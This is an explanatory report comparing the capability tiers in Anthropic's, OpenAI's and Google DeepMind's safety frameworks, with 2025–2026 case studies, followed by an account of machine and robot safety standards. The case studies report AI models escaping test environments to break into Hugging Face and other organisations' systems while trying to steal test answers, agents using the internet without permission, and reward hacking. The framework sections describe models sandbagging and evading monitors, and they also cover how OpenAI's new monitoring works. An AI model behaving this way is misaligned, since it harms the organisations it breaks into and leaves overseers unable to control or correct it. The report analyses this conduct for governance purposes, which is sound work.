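OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the EU. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

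For cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models below High. In cybersecurity, this includes a model that helps about as much as public sources do, or one that gives material technical help with attacks using known methods. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from one framework but describes a lower level in the other. OpenAI must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable and can't deploy the model if it isn't, but no tier comes with a fixed list of safeguards.

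The loss-of-control tiers track deception at an early stage. A Tier 1 model may understand, if prompted, that it is being tested, and may do slightly worse on purpose when told to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. OpenAI also includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. It hasn't settled how to assess manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

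The document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. Most of the document may therefore not apply to a model that stays inside the company, though the Preparedness Framework still can.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its basic unit is the Critical Capability Level, an ability that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The September 2025 version had critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. It also took a more exploratory approach to misaligned models that might undermine human control.

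Google DeepMind uses early warning tests to give itself time to prepare before a model fully acquires a dangerous ability. The tests have an alert threshold, a result suggesting that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches this threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan.

How much warning an alert threshold gives depends on how quickly models improve. Suppose a model reaches a critical level when it can solve 10 out of 12 hacking problems, and each new model usually solves about three more than the last. Models would then normally reach an alert threshold of seven one model before the critical level. But if one model solves six and the next solves 11, the second model passes both thresholds at once.

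Under the 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical level for misuse needs a safety case before external release. The September revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities. The framework also recommends stronger security for more dangerous models, up to about RAND's SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover risks that appear before a critical level. They are the three frameworks' most direct attempt to define levels for the middle of the scale. However, only some domains have a tracked level, and Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model is below every level. In a domain without a tracked level, a model could come very close to the critical level and its risk would still count as acceptable, even if an alert had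 prompted the company to prepare.

### What happens if a rival is less careful?

Safeguards cost money and can slow a company down, and they achieve less if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. All three companies have accounted for this in different ways.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two cases, both limited to models past its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

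Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The commitments also don't apply when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. If its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

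Anthropic's earlier policy required a pause whenever safeguards weren't ready for the next level. Anthropic now firmly commits to delay only for models past the most demanding threshold, and only in certain competitive conditions. On delays, it has moved closer to putting safety at the top level, though its other safeguards start much lower.

OpenAI can reduce its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so how far OpenAI can reduce its own depends mainly on its judgement about overall risk. That judgement could be lenient, because once one dangerous model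 is freely available, a second may seem to add little risk, and each further company could make the same argument.

In a broader clause from 2025, Google DeepMind described its recommended protections as advice for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or which protections it would keep if they didn't.

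### The three frameworks compared

The comparison uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's, with the tracked levels Google DeepMind added in 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Dangerous abilities and, for misalignment, how much access a model has and how heavily people rely on it | Abilities that could lead to severe harm | Abilities that could lead to severe harm, with alerts before the critical level |
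| Which domains have thresholds? | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and exploratory levels for misalignment |
| What applies below the first threshold? | Risk Reports on every released model, plus general rules on use | Testing and general rules on use, but no extra safeguards for that category | Testing, and a response plan after an alert, but the risk counts as acceptable below every level |
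| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Partly at High, and fully at Critical | Yes, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| What does the top tier demand? | Company plans on security, logging, alignment tests and reviewed reports, with stronger arguments recommended for the industry | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Safety cases and, for fully automated AI research, security at about RAND's SL4 |
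| Can rivals' behaviour relax the duties? | Yes, the promises to delay depend on it | Yes, on three conditions | Yes, adoption may depend on what others do |

The companies set thresholds for different domains, so the number of thresholds is a poor guide to how strict a framework is. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for manipulation, and neither company has one for nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that much of the relevant information is classified and that the materials for a weapon are very hard to get, so it treats nuclear and radiological risks as a research category.

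### A model just below a cyber threshold

Suppose a company builds a model that can suggest likely weaknesses in a business's software and write most of the code for an attack. The model makes attacks much faster, but they fail unless a human specialist finishes the code and gets them past one or two obstacles.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this model is probably just below High, because it automates neither the whole attack nor the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The Safety Advisory Group might ask for a deeper study, and staff should start preparing safeguards if the model looks likely to reach High. If nobody can rule out that it is already High, OpenAI may treat it as High, as it says it has done in similar cases. Otherwise, OpenAI can release the model without the framework's cyber safeguards. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the model would fall in Tier 1, and the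 company would still have to judge the residual risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. After releasing the model, Anthropic must include it in a Risk Report, but the report has to cover only the four listed kinds of threat. Anthropic can choose to add cyberattacks to the report, and its general rules for users still forbid malicious hacking, but the policy itself requires no safeguard against cyberattacks.

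If Google DeepMind's early warning tests produced an alert, the company would assess how close the model was to the critical level and plan a response. It would consider the risk acceptable only if the model were also below any tracked level that applied to it.

Now suppose engineers connect the model to a program that tests its code and feeds back the errors, and the combined system can complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without the specialist. This system has crossed OpenAI's High threshold, even though the model is the same. OpenAI's rules require new tests when a significant change in how people can use a model makes the old ones out of date. The system would need security controls, and it would also need misuse safeguards before customers could use it.

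If OpenAI limited the improved system to a small team of its own staff, the security controls would apply, but the misuse safeguards would not. The safeguards against misalignment would be required only if internal use were large-scale. At Anthropic, the size of the team would matter less than what the system could access. If staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to the code for training future models, it might cross the threshold for misaligned AI, even though Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking skills.

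## What happened when models approached and crossed the tiers?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that reached or came close to several of their own thresholds. Some of the resulting problems came from the design of the tiers, such as a threshold that was hard to measure or missing. Others came from a company carrying out its rules badly, or from causes the tiers were never meant to control.

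### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but it hadn't yet determined whether Opus 4 did. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model required, and it said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

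Anthropic deliberately kept the protections narrow. Its classifiers were meant to block help with long, multi-step work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic was mainly worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which would let an attacker get that kind of help repeatedly. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the weights take up a lot of space, this would slow down a thief copying them and make the theft easier to catch.

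The tiers worked well in these two cases. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start work on the new standard while its latest model was still below the threshold, so the protections were ready when it became unsure whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI also acted early on biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold.

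Anthropic was less successful at keeping its protections working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic therefore raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low. The failure was in execution, since the tier had required the right safeguard.

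### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can pass a test of biological knowledge without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

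Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A company can deal with it by adding the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that it couldn't make a strong case to them while it was uncertain itself.

Acting early is also easier when safeguards are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *L* the loss that a safeguard would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. On a simple calculation, the safeguard is worth having if

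*pL* > *C*

A safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth using even if there is only a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If it costs 60% of the loss, the company needs to be fairly confident that the model has crossed, and current tests often can't provide that confidence. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. The possible losses are greater at higher tiers, but a single company may be unable to put some of the safeguards in place, however much it spends. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

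Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because the political climate was hostile to regulation and because it would struggle to meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

The ambiguity is a flaw in the design of the tiers and a good reason to publish fuller risk assessments instead of a simple verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is a weaker reason for cutting back the promise to pause, because the safeguards beyond the thresholds would have been just as expensive even if Anthropic could have measured the thresholds perfectly.

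### Did the policy keep Claude Mythos Preview off the market?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company decided against a general release and offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, states in a footnote that the company's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability that most worried Anthropic could not trigger any safeguard.

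Anthropic also worried that an early version of the model might damage the company's internal systems, so it spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had never done this before.

The thresholds that the policy did contain were difficult to apply:

- **Known weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied strong classifiers anyway.
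- **New weapons.** Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, partly because experts found that it was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. It admitted that on "a very literal reading" of the policy, many models already gave significant help to capable groups, simply by making them more productive. It planned to change the wording, and did so in May.
- **Automated research.** The model had improved faster than the previous trend. Anthropic put this down to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but it was less confident about this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

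The model got top marks on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and on the opinions of staff who had used the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the trends were noisy and the opinions subjective.

When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it to explain how the model affects its latest risk assessment. It did so for Mythos in the system card, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late. The dispute is about when Mythos counted as publicly deployed. If the criticism is right, Anthropic broke one of its own rules, but the missing cyber threshold was a bigger problem.

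Anthropic chose to be more careful with Mythos than its policy required. That could be reassuring, but under the same policy it could have released the model to everyone without crossing a cyber threshold, and a company under more commercial pressure might have done so.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, and Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that they were trying to steal the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the test could measure what they could do.

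OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, so its framework required security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. In February, safety experts had already accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

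Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, argued in July that this defence no longer worked, because the models in the Hugging Face incident had reportedly acted on their own for days. It isn't obvious, though, that a safety test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". The framework was clearest about what had to happen before customers used a model, but the damage in this case happened during testing.

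Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the top tier, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnson thought so too, but noted that the definition was open to dispute. A Critical model has to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review. Anthropic had struggled to tell from laboratory tests whether a model had crossed a biology threshold. The tier of OpenAI's models was unclear even after a successful attack on a real company.

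Monitoring might have caught the models sooner. OpenAI admitted in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of tying safeguards to capability is that when a company underestimates a model, it will also apply safeguards that are too weak.

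Staff had some warning even without that monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, another team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

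OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended. That may have encouraged the behaviour behind the incident, and a better threshold would not have solved this training problem.

The tiers' design was therefore partly to blame, because it left testing less protected than release. But poor execution seems to have been the more immediate cause, since OpenAI could have stopped the test when the alert came in June. According to Capacity, a technology news site, OpenAI said its main lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

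### Astra and the pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Before confirming the Critical rating in September, OpenAI treated Astra with much of the caution that the rating would require, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 at a lower tier.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer. Its later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes another pause in September.

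| When in 2026 | What did OpenAI pause? | What prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Runs of its most advanced models in research clusters, if they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | The possible Critical rating |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Both |
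| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both, as OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. This is the best evidence that a top tier can make a company slow down. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

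The tier's contribution to the slowdown is harder to determine. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its written announcement it cited both the incident and Astra as reasons. It had also paused some work immediately after the incident, before it knew that Astra might be Critical. The September pause also followed a containment failure.

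The Astra case also exposed the gap at the top of the framework, because OpenAI still hadn't specified the safeguards for a Critical model and had to develop them while Astra was already in training. OpenAI let Astra work continue wherever the work met the new security requirements, and paused the rest. This fits the framework if those requirements were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the framework provided and began rewriting it. The Next Web pointed out that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, which OpenAI described as streamlining. The company was therefore revising its rules without the team that had maintained them, though this doesn't show that the team's absence caused any of these problems.

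In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

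### What the new monitoring covers and costs

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it processes a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning for activity such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

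OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This fixes one of the mistakes made in June, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. However, a fast agent could do a lot of damage in the hour that these two steps can take.

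The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. OpenAI's figure covers only the work being monitored, although The Next Web described it as "a fifth of the machine". A company that used half its computing power on such work would need extra computing power equal to about 10% of its total. OpenAI also said that the stronger security had taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

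The new rules still depend partly on capability, since they require monitoring of training and testing only for models at Sol's level or above. For Astra, the monitoring covers every run with tools. If OpenAI underestimated another research model and placed it below Sol, that model could again be exempt from compulsory monitoring.

OpenAI has reasons to set a threshold. Monitoring costs money, and a much weaker model is less likely to break out of a test environment. But a safer rule would require monitoring whenever the company was unsure whether a model was below the threshold.

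OpenAI's new security requirements depend less on capability. OpenAI applies the strictest ones to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other cyber-related work. A weaker model taking a hacking test would therefore get the strongest containment, whatever its rating.

### Safety tests without the usual safeguards

Anthropic had similar problems with testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner built all the tests involved. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left it connected to the real internet.

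Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The company found no other incidents as serious as these four.

The faulty setup and the seven-month delay in noticing the January incident were both execution failures. But Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

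Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so capability tiers had little to do directly with these incidents. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which is significantly less capable than Mythos Preview. A model can therefore break into real systems well before it is capable enough for its maker to withhold it from the public.

The incidents also point to a wider problem with tiers. A company has to test a model's full abilities to know which tier it belongs in, and it often removes some safeguards to do so. Anthropic's models were running without the cyber safeguards it puts on released versions, which is standard in such tests. OpenAI reported separate incidents in tests run by outside organisations, including one by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers to make the test more realistic.

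Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Testers have to lower safeguards to some extent, because a model that refuses every hacking task reveals little about its hacking ability. But a company that strengthens its containment only after seeing the result will run the most dangerous test with the weakest protection. It would be safer to assume before the test that the model is in a higher tier.

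### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed lapses in its own procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. That was another failure to carry out procedures, in the kind of setting that Anthropic's misalignment threshold is meant to cover.

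METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

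The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. Based on some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have realised.

This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's models were already likely to cause a catastrophe in mid-2026. But it means that the risk could rise quickly as models improve. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, their safety is little evidence that more capable models would be safe, and a company needs other safeguards working before its models lose that limitation.

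### The automated research threshold

During 2026, Anthropic became less sure that its models were below its threshold for automated research. In February it judged the risk in this area low, but METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In April it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than before, and in August it reached the same conclusion with still less confidence. By then its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, known as Model 2, to write software and generate training data.

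In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators, who had access to a large amount of private data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research.

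A few days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling in the speed of progress counts.

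Including expected progress is a good feature of the design because it gives a company time to prepare and avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a model has already crossed a line. In this case it also brought into effect Anthropic's plans for automated research and its conditional promises to delay development.

The threshold's main weakness is that it requires a judgement about why models are improving faster. AI might be helping researchers, or the company might have bought more computers or hired more people. Anthropic had attributed the unusually large gains of Mythos Preview to factors other than AI assistance, and outsiders could do little to check this. METR saw much more evidence, but found that much of the private evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other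 developers speed up their own work.

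## How do robot and machine safety standards set requirements without capability levels?

Engineers who design machinery mostly avoid assigning machines to capability tiers, which AI companies have had trouble doing with their models. Instead, they list the ways a particular machine could hurt someone, then decide how reliable each protection has to be. Even a paper cutter that makes no decisions may therefore need the most reliable protection there is.

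### From hazard to safeguard

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues use a paper cutter as a worked example in *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), a guide for the German accident insurers. The operator pushes a stack of paper under a knife by hand, a bar clamps the stack, and the knife comes down. The designers follow six steps, most of them from ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety.

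1. They set the machine's limits, meaning who will use it, where, for what and for how long. One person loads the cutter, other people may be nearby, and it may run for 20 years.
2. They identify the hazards. The bar can crush a hand, the falling knife can cut one off, and the knife can also cut someone while it is at rest.
3. They estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability, and judge whether they need to reduce it.
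4. They design out what they can. A weaker knife wouldn't cut paper, but they can link the knife to the bar so that the bar covers the blade at rest.
5. They add protective functions for the remaining hazards. The knife moves only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand, and a light curtain stops it if anyone else reaches in.
6. They warn users about the risk that remains. Designers may rely on warnings instead of technical protection only in exceptional cases.

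They also check whether any of these measures has created a new hazard, and if so, they go round again.

Unlike the mechanical link in step 4, the light curtain relies on electronics, which can fail, so the designers have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### How reliable must a protective function be?

Robot and machine safety standards use integrity levels. An integrity level grades how reliable one safety function must be, based on the harm its failure could cause. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine controls, has five of these grades, called performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Despite the name, they don't measure how well the machine does its job.

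The designer answers three questions about the hazard. The table gives the resulting grades, following the standard's risk graph as reproduced by Certifico, a machine safety publisher.

| How bad is the injury? | How often are people exposed? | Grade if they may be able to avoid harm | Grade if they can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally heals | Seldom or briefly | a | b |
| Slight, normally heals | Often or for long periods | b | c |
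| Serious, permanent or fatal | Seldom or briefly | c | d |
| Serious, permanent or fatal | Often or for long periods | d | e |

Exposure counts as "often" if it happens more than once every 15 minutes, and as "long" if people spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time in danger.

Each grade limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The last column gives the nearest grade in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, which calls its grades safety integrity levels (SILs).

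| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure at the worst permitted rate, running nonstop | Nearest SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

A dangerous failure is one that would stop a safety function from working if someone needed it, so a light curtain can be in dangerous failure for a week without hurting anyone. A low failure rate alone isn't enough to earn a grade, because designers must also guard against mistakes in the software and the design, which affect every copy of a machine at once.

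The paper cutter's safety functions all need grade *e* because the knife can amputate, the operator's hands are constantly near it, and it falls too fast to dodge.

Designers may lower a grade by one step if a dangerous event is unlikely, for instance because similar machines have had few accidents, but they may not go below the grade of those machines. Hauke and colleagues explain that a good record doesn't prove that the existing protection is better than it needs to be, since the protection may be why there were few accidents.

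### A robot arm, step by step

Suppose a large robot arm welds car parts behind a fence, and opening the gate stops the arm. A worker goes in once an hour for two minutes. The arm could kill her, and it moves too fast for her to avoid. She is inside for only a thirtieth of the time, which counts as brief exposure. The gate's stopping function therefore needs grade *d*.

Changes to the job can alter the grade:

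- If the worker goes in every ten minutes, the grade rises to *e*.
- If the arm has motors too weak to move it quickly, she can step out of the way, and the grade falls to *c*. A speed limit in the ordinary control software wouldn't count, because the software could fail.
- If a better controller lets the arm do 50 more jobs, the grade stays at *d*, unless the new jobs change the possible injuries, the worker's exposure or her chance of getting away.

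These grades have boundaries too, and a worker who enters every 14 minutes gets better protection than one who enters every 16. The second worker still has the safeguard, but it is one grade lower, which means the function may fail three to ten times as often.

The designer now has to show that the stop is reliable enough. It needs the gate sensor, the safety controller and the drives for all six of the arm's joints, and it fails if any one of them does. To a good approximation, the failure rates add up:

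total = sensor + controller + 6 × drive

If the sensor and controller each fail dangerously at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and each of the six drives at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 11 × 10⁻⁷, just over the limit of 10 × 10⁻⁷ for grade *d*. Better drives, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ each, reduce the total to 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit.

### What happens to the grade when the driver leaves?

Carmakers use a similar method under ISO 26262, their standard for electrical and electronic faults. They rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. Controllability is the chance that the driver, or someone else on the road, can prevent the harm. A rating of 1 means that at least 99% of drivers could normally prevent it, 2 means at least 90%, and 3 means fewer than 90%.

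The standard assigns the grades with a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 gives grade A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. At 6 or below, the carmaker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

For example, a fault that makes a car drift out of its lane on a motorway could cause a fatal crash, so its severity is 3. People often drive on motorways, so its exposure is 4.

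| Who can correct the steering? | Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver with both hands on the wheel, and nearly all drivers would manage | 1 | 8 | B |
| A driver supervising with hands off, and most would manage | 2 | 9 | C |
| Nobody | 3 | 10 | D |

The road, speed and fault are the same in each row, so the grade rises only because there is less human help. At grade D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times stricter than at B or C.

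SAE's driving levels record who is supposed to provide the fallback. This method also takes into account whether that person could actually do it, which is an advantage in the middle levels. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 28% of supervising drivers hit an obstacle. If the same share failed to correct a steering fault, only 72% would cope, so controllability would be rated 3 and the car would need grade D even with a driver in the seat.

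The weak point is that the grade falls if the carmaker overestimates what drivers can do. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a car has no fault but fails to recognise an obstacle, a separate standard, ISO 21448, applies.

### How ISO 10218 classifies industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because it has no tool or task yet. Part 2 covers the finished installation. The old edition set the same requirements for every industrial robot regardless of size, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm. These requirements were a heavy burden for the makers of small, weak arms.

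The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the classes, and a force test for the weaker one, among the main changes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg;
- the point where its tool attaches can't move faster than 250 mm per second;
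- it can't press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes.

All other robots are Class II. The limits apply to what the hardware can physically do, so software restrictions don't count. Safety functions need only meet performance level *b* in Class I, but must meet the stricter level *d* in Class II.

The threshold between Class I and Class II is based on only one kind of capability, which is the capability to hit or crush someone. An arm run by the most advanced AI could be in Class I, while a huge arm that only repeats one movement is in Class II.

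The 50-newton limit comes from experiments at the University of Mainz, which found that pain began at higher forces in every part of the body studied. The standard's test spreads this force over half a square centimetre, which gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. If the arm were fitted with a knife whose edge touched a hundredth of a square centimetre, the same force would give a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, but the arm would still be in Class I because the class doesn't depend on the tool.

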